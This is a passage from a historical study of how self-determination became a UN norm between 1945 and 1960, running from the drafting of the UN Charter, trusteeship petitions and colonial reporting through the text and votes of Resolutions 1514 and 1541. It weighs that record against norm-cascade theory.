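These telegrams, pamphlets and memoranda show that people invoked the Charter, and often how soon, but they can't prove that it moved anyone to oppose colonial rule. Reeves's main finding is that Saw and Azikiwe were using the Charter for projects they already had. Saw had sat in the Burmese legislature since 1928 and had sought the premiership since 1938. Azikiwe had clashed with the Gold Coast authorities in the 1930s over an article in his newspaper there. Saw's case is the clearest because he is on record as wanting dominion status both before and after the Charter was issued on 14 August 1941. The governor noticed Saw's expectations rising, so the Charter may have affected how hard Saw pushed.

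Reeves also shows how much personal ambition there was in both campaigns. This fits poorly with the usual account of norm entrepreneurs, in which Finnemore and Sikkink credit them with empathy and commitment to an idea, although ambitious people can spread norms as well as selfless people can. Reeves thinks the failure of these proposals mattered in itself. They were among the last of many requests for power within a reformed empire, and after they were refused, complete and immediate independence looked more realistic. If so, the Charter helped end the British Empire partly because the government refused to honour it.

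None of the official answers shows a government giving way to a norm, but ministers did treat the Charter's wording as a risk. Amery wrote in his diary on the day of the announcement that Britain would "pay dearly in the end" for it. Reeves finds that Amery and Churchill then avoided giving Saw anything that Saw or a successor could later use against them. In the meantime, staying silent had few consequences for them. Azikiwe could print an unanswered telegram on his front page, but in 1943 no international assembly existed where another government could ask Britain why it had not replied.

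## The UN Charter and the supervision of colonies, 1945–1959

The UN Charter created such an assembly two years later. Fifty governments negotiated the text in San Francisco between April and June 1945, working from an outline that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had drawn up at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington the previous autumn. The outline mentioned neither colonies nor self-determination. Gilchrist (1945), in *Colonial Questions at the San Francisco Conference*, calls the absence of colonies the outline's most important omission, since the League Covenant had covered them. Gilchrist had worked on mandates for the League and served on the conference staff.

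The finished Charter deals with the subject in four articles, and the wording differs from one to the next.

| Article | What it covers | Aim it names | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(2) | Purposes of the UN | Friendly relations based on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" | None |
| 55 | Economic and social cooperation | The same phrase | None |
| 73 | All dependent territories | "Self-government" | Technical reports, for those outside the trusteeship system |
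| 76 | Trust territories | "Self-government or independence" | Reports, petitions and visits |

In the Charter, a non-self-governing territory is a colony or other dependency outside the trusteeship system. A trust territory is one that a state governs under a separate agreement with the UN. In both cases, the governing state is called the administering power.

### How self-determination entered Article 1

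At the Soviet Union's insistence, the four sponsoring powers added self-determination to their joint amendments to the draft UN Charter, as a basis for "friendly relations among nations". Spijkers (2011), in *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values*, traces the phrase through the conference papers and finds that none of the smaller states had asked for it, not even those that were not yet fully independent. Neither Article 1 nor Article 55 of the Charter obliges a state to grant self-determination.

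Belgium complained that the phrase confused peoples with states. Friendly relations are between states, but the Belgian note took "peoples" to mean national groups that do not identify with the population of their state. Spijkers adds that promoting the rights of such groups could draw outsiders into a country's domestic affairs, which would not improve relations between states. Belgium proposed mentioning the equality of states and the self-determination of peoples separately, but the conference rejected the change.

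The committee responsible never settled what the phrase meant. On 14 May some delegates argued that it matched the wishes of peoples everywhere, while others would accept it only if it meant self-government and not a right to secede. The committee did not adopt this narrower definition. Its report said only that self-determination required a free and genuine expression of the people's will, unlike the staged versions that Germany and Italy had used. On 15 June, members of the committee coordinating the final text were still asking whether the phrase covered secession. They suggested that the original committee clarify it, but it never did.

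The French text of the Charter is stronger than the English. The United Nations' *Article 1 (2)* quotes the French as giving peoples a *droit à disposer d'eux-mêmes*, a right to decide for themselves, where the English has only a "principle". The Charter thus used both words, and governments spent much of the 1950s arguing from it over whether self-determination was a principle or a right.

### Why only trust territories were promised independence

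At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a new trusteeship system could take in League mandates, territory detached from enemy states, and any colony whose ruler volunteered it. No colonial power ever volunteered one. Churchill disliked the idea and feared a scheme in which countries such as Egypt and Ethiopia could call the British Empire to account. The American navy wanted to keep the Pacific islands it was capturing from Japan, so the United States obtained a special category of "strategic" trust territory, which came under the Security Council, where Washington had a veto.

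The conference's trusteeship committee argued mainly over the word "independence". The American draft provided only for self-government in trust territories, in forms suited to each. China wanted the general statement of principles to include independence for all colonial peoples. According to the Official News Service's *Dependent Peoples*, a press report of 23 May, the major powers answered that this would not be appropriate in every case and offered to name independence in a different section. Britain's delegate held that dependent peoples wanted more self-government, and that independence "would come, if at all, by natural development". The Soviet delegate replied that self-determination was already among the purposes of the organization and could hardly be left out of the trusteeship chapter. He was using a vague phrase that the sponsors had accepted in one committee to press for a more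 specific one in another.

On 8 June the committee unanimously adopted the American compromise of "self-government or independence", depending on each territory's circumstances and "the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned". The US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, told his colleagues the next morning that the five major powers had agreed to use the Atlantic Charter's language on self-determination. The matching words come from the Atlantic Charter's second clause, on territorial changes. The article omitted the third clause, which Saw, Azikiwe and the ANC had all relied on.

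Article 73 began as a British proposal. Its first version applied the League's language about peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" to every dependency, but a subcommittee replaced this with more modern wording. Australia went much further, proposing stricter UN supervision and a power to place colonies under trusteeship without the consent of the state that owned them. Gilchrist credits the article to pressure from Australia, the United States and China, and partly to a feeling that "the liberals deserved to get something". One colonial power, which he does not name, refused to take part in any joint pledge and had the words "they undertake" removed. As a result, the article was formally a set of unilateral declarations within a binding treaty.

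Gilchrist explains that the article did not mention "independence" because no colonial power except the United States regarded it as the normal outcome of colonial rule, and because this was "a conference of governments and not of dependent peoples". A Philippine delegate argued that the article's reference to "free political institutions" could include independence if the inhabitants wanted it, and Gilchrist was inclined to agree. Spijkers points out that the committee's official report shows that most delegates disagreed. Just before the vote, the Dutch delegate asked whether the article dealt with forced labour and the humiliation caused by assertions of racial superiority. The Americans said that it contained an implicit "moral obligation" to try to overcome them.

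The colonial powers had therefore conceded the word "independence" where they had the least to lose. Only eleven territories ever came under trusteeship, and ten of them had been League mandates, for which the governing states already had to answer to an international body.

### A petition from Makénéné

The Charter created the Trusteeship Council to supervise trust territories and gave it more power than the League's mandates commission had held. The Council drew up a questionnaire for the administering powers' annual reports and accepted petitions. It also sent missions to visit the territories, which the League had never been able to do. Half its members were administering powers, and it decided by simple majority, so the administering powers could block any proposal by voting together. But the Council worked under the General Assembly, where they were heavily outnumbered.

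On 25 February 1955 the people of Makénéné, in French Cameroon, held a general assembly and adopted a motion complaining of harassment. The principal signatory was their traditional chief, Thomas Siankam, who also held office in the Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), a nationalist party that wanted independence and the reunification of the French and British Cameroons. The UN registered the motion as petition number 552 from the territory. The administering power could file written observations on a petition, after which the UN Secretariat summarized the file for the Trusteeship Council's Standing Committee on Petitions. The committee then reported to the Council, which voted on a resolution. The UN working paper on the Makénéné petition is dated January 1957, nearly two years after the meeting, and by then France had banned the UPC. The paper cross-references earlier complaints that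 followed the same route, including one about incidents in the town of Ndikiniméki in July 1954 and others about the airfield at Douala.

Part of the delay came from the number of petitions. The historian Meredith Terretta (2013), who studies how African activists used the trusteeship system, puts the total at tens of thousands from Togo, the Cameroons, Tanganyika, Somaliland, Ruanda-Urundi and South West Africa. By July 1955 the committee had reached its 138th report, *Petitions concerning the Trust Territory of the Cameroons under French administration* (United Nations, 1955). The Council then began to deal with petitions in batches. In July 1957 it passed a single resolution (United Nations, 1957) on petitions from several UPC committees, a student association in Toulouse and a number of individuals. In September 1959 *Eighty-seven petitions dealing with general problems concerning the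 Cameroons under British Administration* (United Nations, 1959) covered the French territory as well, in ten pages, an average of about a ninth of a page per petition.

The petitions also covered matters other than independence. A visiting mission to the British Cameroons received complaints about high prices, low wages, poor schools and land that the inhabitants wanted back, according to the caption of UN Photo's *U.N. Trusteeship Mission Visits British Cameroons*. Some petitioners opposed the nationalists. The United Nations' *Two petitions concerning the Cameroons under French Administration* (1957) contains accusations of murder, kidnapping, arson and looting against UPC members. Terretta emphasizes that activists combined the Charter and the trusteeship agreements with the Universal Declaration of 1948 to argue that self-determination was a human right.

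The procedure offered little protection to petitioners who complained of repression. In November 1958 the Council circulated the United Nations' *Fifty-Three Petitions Containing Complaints Relating to Various Repressive Measures in the Cameroons* (1958), which protest against brutality in five regions of the French territory and are dated between 11 August and 4 October. On 13 September, French troops killed the UPC's leader, Ruben Um Nyobè, who had addressed a committee of the General Assembly in 1952. The France Cameroon Commission, a recent historical inquiry, concluded that France had waged a war of decolonization in the territory. Anyone in New York who read the petitions knew at the time that something of the kind was happening, but it continued. Terretta's 2012 article on the subject takes its title from the complaint "We Had Been Fooled into Thinking that the UN Watches over the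 Entire World".

The best-known case from Tanganyika, which was under British administration, began in 1951, when the government evicted some 3,000 Meru farmers to make room for European ranches. Their spokesman, Kirilo Japhet, travelled to New York the following year to present the complaint in person. The Trusteeship Council expressed regret. A draft resolution asking Britain to return the land won a majority in a General Assembly committee but fell short of the two-thirds it needed in the full Assembly, and Britain did not reverse the eviction.

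The indirect effects were larger. A visiting mission in 1954 suggested that Tanganyika might govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain thought this premature and rejected the idea of a timetable. Julius Nyerere, whose nationalist party was less than a year old, went to New York in March 1955 to argue for a timetable before the Trusteeship Council, and returned home much better known. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, well before the mission's forecast.

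Togo offers the best evidence of the system's influence. In 1947 Sylvanus Olympio appeared before the Trusteeship Council to ask for the unification of the Ewe, a people divided by the border between British and French territory. The Ewe were never unified, and British Togoland joined the Gold Coast after a UN plebiscite in 1956. But UN supervision of the 1958 election in French Togoland probably helped Olympio's party defeat the politicians the French administration had favoured. He led the country to independence two years later.

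It is harder to show that trusteeship brought independence sooner. Togo and French Cameroon became independent in 1960, but so did most French colonies in Africa, whose inhabitants had no right to petition the UN. Tanganyika became independent only ten months before Uganda, which was not a trust territory, and two years before Kenya, which had a large settler population and had just been through a rebellion.

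### Reporting on the other colonies

Petitioners from colonies outside the trusteeship system had no such procedure. In 1953 the chiefs of Nyasaland, a British protectorate, protested to the UN that Britain was merging their country into a Central African Federation without consulting them. Ibhawoh recounts that Britain threatened to stop cooperating with the UN's trusteeship committee if the committee considered the petition. Britain, France and Belgium also strongly opposed proposals to let colonized peoples in general petition the UN on human rights.

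Article 73(e) of the Charter required administering powers to send the Secretary-General regular statistics and other technical information on economic, social and educational conditions, subject to "security and constitutional considerations". It did not require political information or specify what anyone should do with the reports. Gilchrist thought in 1945 that the article was far from giving the UN authority to meddle in colonial affairs, though he expected other states to discuss the reports in public.

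In 1946 eight governments (Australia, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States) listed 74 territories. *Independence of Colonial Peoples*, an encyclopedia article, gives their combined population as about 215 million, with individual populations ranging from 100 on Pitcairn Island to 73 million in the Netherlands Indies. The total is far below the 644 million of 1938, mainly because India had its own seat at the UN and was not on the list.

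Disputes over the reports began at once. In 1947 the Assembly set up a special committee to examine them. Belgium objected that colonies were a matter of domestic jurisdiction, in which the Charter forbids the UN to intervene, and that Article 73 was merely a unilateral declaration. It also argued that the article did not require political information, according to the United Nations record of the debate. The Assembly went ahead despite these objections. In 1949 it turned the special committee into the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories, with equal numbers of administering and other states, and adopted a standard questionnaire on nearly every aspect of economic, social and educational life.

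The administering powers did not have to report on a territory that governed itself, which gave them an obvious way to avoid reporting. Britain stopped reporting on Malta after 1946. France stopped reporting on Guadeloupe and Martinique, which it had made overseas departments with the same rights as departments in France, and on New Caledonia, which it considered sufficiently autonomous. By 1949 the committee was receiving reports on 56 of the 74 territories.

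The Charter did not define its test, "a full measure of self-government", so the argument turned to who should apply it. The administering powers believed that each could decide for its own territories. In 1949 the Assembly claimed a responsibility to express its opinion on the principles they were using. It appointed a committee in 1952 to list the criteria of self-government, and in 1953 it voted that it had the authority to decide, based on the list, whether a power still had to submit reports.

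The Assembly did not force any administering power to resume reporting during the 1950s. It approved the end of reports on Puerto Rico, Greenland, Suriname and Curaçao between 1953 and 1955, and on Alaska and Hawaii in 1959, but in each case the administering power had already announced that it would stop. Needing approval still put pressure on these governments to make concessions. To win approval for Puerto Rico, the American delegate told the Assembly that if the island's legislature ever voted for independence, President Eisenhower would recommend that Congress grant it. Even then, more members abstained or voted against than voted in favour. Portugal, which joined the UN in 1955, avoided the procedure by maintaining that it had no colonies, only overseas provinces.

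This went far beyond what Britain had proposed in 1945. A duty to send statistics to the Secretary-General had become an annual examination by a standing committee, and the Assembly claimed the final say on when the examination could stop. The encyclopedia article attributes the change to an Assembly majority that was hostile to colonialism from the start, and to the colonial powers' reluctance to appear permanently in the minority. The majority's hostility is clear from the votes, but UN records cannot establish the colonial powers' motives.

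### Belgium's argument about subject peoples in every state

Belgium made a more ambitious argument. Article 73 applies to "territories whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government", and does not mention colonies, oceans or Europeans. Belgian diplomats therefore argued that it covered indigenous and tribal peoples anywhere who had no real part in their government, including the forest peoples of South America and the hill peoples of India and Burma. They pointed out that members of the League had promised in its Covenant to treat the native inhabitants of all territories under their control justly. They argued that if Belgium had to report on the Congo, Brazil and India had to report on these groups too, and that it was unfair for states with subject peoples of their own to judge others. Belgium took the same approach to self-determination at the Commission on Human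 Rights in 1952, when its delegate proposed amending an American draft so that it would apply to all states and "not to colonial Powers only", according to the United Nations summary.

Latin American and Asian governments replied that this was not the Charter's intended meaning. The drafting record supports them, since the British proposal behind Article 73 was about "dependent territories", and the eight governments that drew up lists in 1946, including Belgium's, had named overseas possessions. Article 74 also contrasts these territories with their rulers' "metropolitan areas", a distinction that makes little sense for a people living inside the metropolitan area. The Latin American and Asian governments added that their indigenous inhabitants, unlike the Congolese, were citizens with the same legal rights as everyone else. They also suspected that Belgium wanted to make the duty to report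 so broad that nobody would enforce it.

The Belgian argument was the weaker interpretation of Article 73, but it was much harder to answer as a criticism of the majority, because legal equality on paper meant little to many indigenous peoples and the governments that rejected the argument had a direct interest in doing so. The Assembly eventually settled the point in December 1960 by limiting the duty under Article 73 to territories that are "geographically separate" from the country administering them and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. Critics have called this the salt-water test. It gave the people of Angola, still under Portuguese rule, a claim that the Nagas of north-eastern India, who also wanted independence, did not have.

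### From a principle to a right

The campaign to tie self-determination to human rights, which Reus-Smit describes, ran alongside these disputes through a different part of the UN. In February 1952 the Assembly accepted the proposal of the Asian and Arab states and instructed the Commission on Human Rights to put an article on self-determination into the draft covenants. In the Commission that spring, the colonial powers tried to limit the article's effect. Britain proposed leaving open for the time being whether it should go into one covenant or both (United Nations minutes record). France's delegate took a firmer position. By an opponent's account in the United Nations minutes, he said he could in no circumstances advise his government to accept the article, because it would amount to a hostile attitude towards the administering powers. Pakistan worried that the article might become a mere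 declaration and wanted it to come with a system for ensuring progress.

On 16 December 1952 the Assembly adopted Resolution 637, in three parts. The first called self-determination a prerequisite for all other human rights. It recommended that administering powers recognize and promote this right in their territories, and that the inhabitants' wishes be established by plebiscite or other democratic means. This part passed by 40 votes to 14, with 6 abstentions. In the second, the Assembly asked those powers to voluntarily include political progress in their reports under Article 73(e), information that Belgium had said they did not owe. In the third, it told the Commission to keep preparing recommendations (United Nations, *Recommendations Concerning International Respect for the Right of Peoples and Nations*).

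This vote fits poorly with the norm-cascade model. Forty of the UN's sixty members had now endorsed self-determination as a right of colonized peoples, about twice the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the usual minimum for a tipping point, but the great wave of independences came eight years later. One could answer that most of the forty had no colonies and gave up nothing by voting in favor, while the critical states, Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, all voted against. In that case, the number of supporters is a poor guide to when the norm tipped, and supporting the model requires evidence that the colonial powers themselves changed their minds.

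The covenant article reached the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, in 1955. Greece, which was then demanding self-determination for British-ruled Cyprus, repeated that no other right was secure without self-determination (United Nations minutes). The most substantial objection was about definition. At an earlier meeting, one delegate had said that who was entitled to self-determination, and what exercising it involved, was "still too vague" for his government to accept without reservation (United Nations record). The Charter had left the same question unanswered in 1945.

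The committee adopted an article stating that all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status", but it did not define a people. The article requires every state that joins the covenants to promote the right, "including" those that administer dependent territories, so it partly reflects Belgium's demand for a universal duty. In *Human Rights, Empire, and After*, Burke, Duranti and Moses regard the rapid elevation of self-determination to a foundational human right as an early Third World project, much more radical than the Universal Declaration.

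The text is now Article 1 of both covenants. The committee approved it by 33 votes to 12, with 13 abstentions, and the main colonial powers again voted no. A committee vote on a treaty article is not strictly comparable with a full Assembly vote on a recommendation, but support was clearly weaker for a text that would bind the states that ratified it.

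## Resolution 1514: drafting, text and vote

The UN had sixty members when an Assembly committee approved the covenant article on self-determination in 1955. By October 1960 it had ninety-nine, including seventeen states that had joined that year, all of them African except Cyprus. *Focus on Africa*, Courtney's account of the session for the magazine *Africa South*, puts the Afro-Asian group at 46 members after they joined. The group's size in earlier years can be counted from UN membership records by leaving out China, Israel and South Africa, which did not belong to it.

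| Date | Afro-Asian group | UN members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 1945 | 11 | 51 | 22% |
| December 1952 | 17 | 60 | 28% |
| End of 1959 | 29 | 82 | 35% |
| October 1960 | 46 | 99 | 46% |

In 1960 the Afro-Asian group was four votes short of a majority, though people often say it had one. It could block any resolution that needed two-thirds, and with the Soviet bloc's nine votes it could win a simple majority. Even with those nine, it needed about eleven more votes from Latin America or the West to reach two-thirds if every member voted.

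### Khrushchev's proposal and the Afro-Asian draft

The Soviet Union first proposed a declaration. On 23 September 1960, Khrushchev told the Assembly that tens of millions of people were still living in "colonial slavery" (*Speech by Mr. Khrushchev, Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1960). The accompanying memorandum put the figure at more than 100 million. According to the United Nations *Yearbook* for 1960, his draft called for complete independence "forthwith" for all colonies, an end to foreign possessions and leased areas on other states' territory, and respect for the sovereignty of every state. The leased areas would have included many Western military bases. The Assembly agreed to debate the item in full session instead of in committee, and more than seventy delegations spoke between 28 November and 14 December.

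American officials were already worried about their country's reputation. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations to the Department*, sent on 26 October, the delegation in New York complained about instructions to vote against several milder resolutions on colonies. It warned that votes counted for more than "all anti-colonial speeches or professions", and that the United States would be in a small minority with South Africa, Portugal and Spain.

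Washington planned to have other countries defeat the Soviet item. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* lists three methods in order of preference: a moderate rival resolution, amendments to the Soviet text, and a large number of abstentions or negative votes. The Department wanted "friendly Afro-Asians" to take the lead, and Secretary of State Christian Herter had asked the prime minister of Malaya to help.

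Asian and African delegations were meanwhile working on their own texts, and by 1 November Guinea and Iran had each produced one. In a further telegram, the U.S. Department of State noted growing opposition within the group to fixed dates for independence. The telegram also contained an American draft, one clause of which is almost word for word the first paragraph of the final Declaration. Both passages were copied from the final communiqué of the 1955 Bandung conference. The State Department had evidently borrowed the language of the governments it hoped to attract, so the similarity does not show that the Americans wrote part of Resolution 1514.

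Cambodia introduced the Afro-Asian draft on 28 November on behalf of 26 countries, and the number of sponsors eventually rose to 43, including all seventeen new members. Indonesia's delegate said that the drafting had taken about four weeks and had produced "a happy compromise" between very different views. Several sponsors thanked the Soviet Union for raising the subject, but Tunisia's delegate explained that they did not want colonialism to become another front in the struggle between East and West.

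### The seven paragraphs

The United Nations' *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) opens with a long preamble, proclaims the need to bring colonialism to "a speedy and unconditional end", and then sets out seven numbered paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 declares that subjecting peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" denies fundamental human rights and violates the UN Charter. The colonial powers, however, had accepted duties towards the inhabitants of their colonies in 1945 on the assumption that ruling them was lawful. Britain's delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, responded that the paragraph did not apply to British territories because Britain governed them in accordance with the Charter.

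Paragraph 2 gives all peoples the right to self-determination, in wording the sponsors took from the draft human rights covenants. Like the covenants, it does not define a people.

Under paragraph 3, a territory's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Colonial governments had delayed independence on that ground for decades. Ormsby-Gore accepted the paragraph on the understanding that a pretext meant "fabricated grounds", which left real unpreparedness as a valid reason for delay. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, feared that the paragraph made preparation irrelevant. The British reading fits the word "pretext", but it gives the paragraph little effect if the colonial power decides which grounds are fabricated. India's delegate said that the Declaration allowed no ground for delay.

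Paragraph 3 set down in a UN text the change Jackson describes in the rule for admitting states, which had already happened in practice. Belgium had given up the Congo in June 1960, when the country had at most a few dozen university graduates, and by December the Congo was in the middle of an army mutiny, a secession and a constitutional crisis. The sponsors knew this when they wrote paragraph 3. They blamed the crisis on Belgian interference, while Canada's delegate warned that history interrupted too hastily "takes its own revenge".

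Paragraph 4 calls for an end to armed action and repression against dependent peoples. France was then fighting in Algeria. Wadsworth objected that the wording seemed to forbid even ordinary policing.

Several sponsors considered paragraph 5 the most important. It calls for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the inhabitants of trust territories, non-self-governing territories and "all other territories which have not yet attained independence". The last category closed the loophole Portugal had used by calling its colonies provinces. "Steps" was softer than Khrushchev's "forthwith", since a government could take a step immediately and still not complete the transfer for years.

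Paragraph 6 condemns any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country". The most obvious use was against a colonial power that split a territory before leaving, or against a province such as Katanga, which had broken away from the Congo with Belgian support. But the text says "a country", without saying whether that means a colony, a new state or an older state with a claim on its neighbour, and governments used it in all these senses. United Nations' *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960), the record of the final session, shows how far apart they were:

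- Indonesia, which had helped to write the paragraph, said that it was aimed at Dutch rule in western New Guinea, a territory Indonesia claimed as its own. The Dutch delegate replied that no honest reading could deny self-determination to the people of that one territory.
- Guatemala had proposed an amendment to protect a state's right to recover lost territory, because it claimed Belize from Britain. It withdrew the amendment after Indonesia said that paragraph 6 already covered the point.
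- Morocco cited Mauritania, which it regarded as part of Morocco. Mauritania had become independent from France on 28 November, the day the debate opened.

In the Moroccan and Indonesian versions, a rule against breaking up countries overrode the wishes of the people living in the disputed area. The Declaration doesn't rank paragraph 2 against paragraph 6. In most places, the effect was that colonies became independent within the borders the colonial power had drawn. This gave nothing to peoples such as the Ewe, whom those borders divided.

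Paragraph 7 requires all states to observe the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the new Declaration, and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Newly independent governments were thus using the same document to ask for protection against foreign criticism.

### The votes of 14 December

The Assembly voted on the Soviet draft first. It rejected the three demands by 35 votes to 32 with 30 abstentions, and the rest of the text by 43 to 25 with 29 abstentions. The Soviet delegation then tried to amend the Afro-Asian draft so that every colony would be independent by the end of 1961. Ghana unsuccessfully urged the delegation to withdraw the amendment, and the Assembly rejected the deadline by 47 votes to 29 with 22 abstentions.

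Only 16 of the 43 sponsors supported the deadline. Of the 17 states that had just joined, three voted for it (Mali, Somalia and Togo), five voted against, eight abstained and one was absent. Some of the reluctance was tactical, because the sponsors had agreed to resist all amendments. India said it would be delighted to see colonialism end by that date but wanted a statement of principles that people could cite at any time. Ceylon abstained because it thought an appeal to negotiate might weaken the right of colonized peoples to rebel.

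The Afro-Asian draft then passed by 89 votes to none. The nine abstainers were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Dominican Republic governed dependent territories. Dahomey (now Benin), one of the sponsors, missed the vote and later asked the president to record that it would have voted in favour.

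Two administering powers, the Netherlands and New Zealand, voted yes. The Dutch delegate found some of the wording inaccurate but said his government already followed the same principles in New Guinea, its last non-self-governing territory. The vote also suited Dutch policy, because if the Papuans had a right to choose their own future, Indonesia could not simply take over the territory.

### Why the United States abstained

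The United States had intended to vote yes. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, dated 9 December, Macmillan wrote that he was "very shocked" to learn of this. He said that Herter had called the Declaration "a nauseating document" in conversation with the British ambassador. (The State Department's editors found no American record of the conversation, so the word "nauseating" comes only from the British account.) He also said that the American delegate planned to criticize every paragraph, and he did not see how anyone would get credit for supporting a text after condemning each part of it. He asked Eisenhower to join Britain "at least on a decision to abstain".

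The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that day's telephone calls about the decision. At 10:50 in the morning, Eisenhower suggested to Herter that they abstain. Herter pointed out that the resolution would pass anyway, and the president replied that "a question arises when our strongest ally feels this way". He also proposed persuading some African delegations to abstain, and thought that Senegal's prime minister might agree. Senegal, a sponsor of the resolution, voted yes. At 6:15 in the evening, Eisenhower called from Augusta, Georgia, and told Herter that the United States would abstain, much as they would like to vote in favour. Wadsworth told Herter the next day that he did not like the decision. Eisenhower (1960) replied to Macmillan in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan* that the decision had been "a most difficult one" and that his government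 still supported the general principles.

Four days later Wadsworth defended the American vote in the Assembly, though he had opposed it. He said the Declaration ignored what the administering powers had achieved, treated full independence as the only acceptable goal, and might break up territories that would do better inside a larger state. These objections were probably sincere, since the Americans had planned to raise them in any case. But before Macmillan wrote, the Americans had intended to vote yes despite them. When the Labour MP Fenner Brockway asked in the Commons what Macmillan had said to Eisenhower, Macmillan answered that such consultations were confidential (Hansard, 26 January 1961).

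The abstention was unpopular within the American delegation. Courtney reports that Zelma Watson George, a Black member of the delegation, stood and applauded when the resolution passed, and told reporters she believed the whole delegation had wanted to vote for it.

### Resolution 1541

The next day the Assembly adopted a more technical text on two questions the Declaration had left open: which places were colonies, and whether they could choose anything other than independence. The United Nations' *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960), or Resolution 1541, contains twelve principles for deciding when a state must report on a territory under Article 73 of the Charter. A committee of six governments had drafted them, three with colonies (Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and three without (India, Mexico and Morocco).

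The test has two steps. Under the first, the salt-water test, a territory is presumed to be a colony if it is both separate and distinct from the country that administers it. Other facts, such as its legal status, economy and history, may then be considered. If they put the territory "arbitrarily" in a subordinate position, they support the presumption.

The presumption applies to Angola, which is thousands of kilometres from Portugal and has an overwhelmingly African population. Portugal answered that its constitution made Angola a province. But in 1960 Portuguese law still classed most Angolans as "natives" without the rights of citizens, which counts against Portugal under the second step. The presumption does not apply to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, which Britain had described in the debate as the world's "three newest colonies", because they adjoin Russia and so fail the test of geographical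 separation.

A territory could stop being a colony in three ways:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Independence | None stated |
| Free association with an independent state | A free and democratic choice; the territory writes its own internal constitution and can change its status later |
| Integration with an independent state | Complete equality of rights and representation; "an advanced stage of self-government" beforehand; a fair vote by all adults, which the UN may supervise |

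For generations, a colony had to prove that it was ready for independence. Under the conditions, it had to show political maturity only if it wanted to merge with another state, and paragraph 3 of the Declaration ruled out any such test for colonies seeking independence. The requirement for integration made sense because a colonial power could easily stage a vote for it, and integration, unlike free association, came with no right to reconsider.

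Courtney gives the vote on Resolution 1541 as 69 to 2, with 21 abstentions. Portugal and South Africa voted against, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union abstained. A companion resolution, 1542, named nine Portuguese territories, including Angola, Mozambique, Macau and Goa, and declared that Portugal must report on them without further delay. Portugal refused. Spain, which like Portugal had called its colonies provinces, had just told the Assembly that it would start reporting.

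### Did anticolonial thinkers extend self-determination or remake it?

Getachew (2019) argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* that English-speaking Black thinkers and politicians "reinvented" self-determination to fit a different understanding of empire. Her subjects include Azikiwe, Nkrumah, Nyerere, W. E. B. Du Bois and the Trinidadian writer George Padmore. She disputes the intellectual history in a familiar account, which holds that self-determination was a Western principle, that Woodrow Wilson popularized it for Europe after the First World War, and that the colonies then demanded their share of it.

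The people Getachew studies saw empire as both the rule of one country by another and a world system, in which colonization and slavery had drawn Africa, Asia and the Americas into a single economy on unequal terms and ranked their peoples by race. National independence would end foreign rule but not this wider domination, so they thought self-determination required new international rules and institutions as well as new states. Getachew calls the attempt to build them "worldmaking". She identifies three such projects: making self-determination a right at the UN, forming regional federations, and demanding a New International Economic Order, a plan to redistribute wealth and economic power between countries. On the night Ghana became independent, Nkrumah told the crowd in Accra that its independence was "meaningless" unless it was linked to the liberation of all Africa.

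The Declaration supports her in several places. Paragraph 1 condemns domination and exploitation, which can outlast foreign rule, whereas the Atlantic Charter had referred to peoples choosing their form of government. The preamble affirms that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth. Many sponsors said in the debate that economic freedom was as essential as political freedom, and that interference by former rulers made a mockery of independence. Paragraph 3 also removes the ranking of peoples by readiness, which Wilson's version of self-determination had left in place and on which the mandates of 1919 had depended.

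Other parts of the text fit her account less well. Paragraphs 6 and 7 protect borders and forbid interference, which is what states have traditionally wanted from international law, and nothing in the Declaration creates an institution to prevent economic domination. The drafters were also more varied than the people she writes about. Ghana took part, but so did Iran, Indonesia and Guinea, and more than a quarter of the sponsors were former French colonies, some of which remained close to France. She has a strong case that the right of 1960 was a different idea from the principle of 1919, but not all 43 governments shared the larger ambition behind it.

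Her argument is also a problem for norm-cascade theory. In that theory, a standard spreads from early adopters to late ones, which assumes that they all adopt the same standard. If later adopters changed its content, counts of supporters in 1945 and 1960 measure support for different norms.

### Three dates for the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have accepted it. For self-determination, this share is the number of states that had accepted the norm divided by the total number of states. UN membership can serve as the total, although it leaves out a few countries such as Switzerland. The hard part is deciding what counts as acceptance. The table gives the share at the three obvious dates, then under three stricter measures for 1960.

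| Date | What counts as acceptance | States | Share | One third reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Signing a Charter that mentions self-determination | 51 of 51 | 100% | Yes |
| 1952 | Voting to call it a right | 40 of 60 | 67% | Yes |
| 1960 | Sponsoring the Declaration | 43 of 99 | 43% | Yes |
| 1960 | Sponsoring it, among states that were members before 1960 | 26 of 82 | 32% | No |
| 1960 | Voting for independence by the end of 1961 | 29 of 99 | 29% | No |
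| 1960 | Voting for the Declaration, among powers with dependent territories | 2 of 10 | 20% | No |

The figures in the first three rows fall over fifteen years because they measure different acts, not because the norm lost support. Signing the Charter committed no government to giving up a colony, while sponsoring the Declaration meant helping to write a demand that others do so, a harder step that fewer governments take. When measured consistently by votes for self-determination as a right, support rose from 67 per cent in 1952 to 90 per cent in 1960. But support had already passed one third at the first vote, so this measure can't identify a tipping point in 1960 either.

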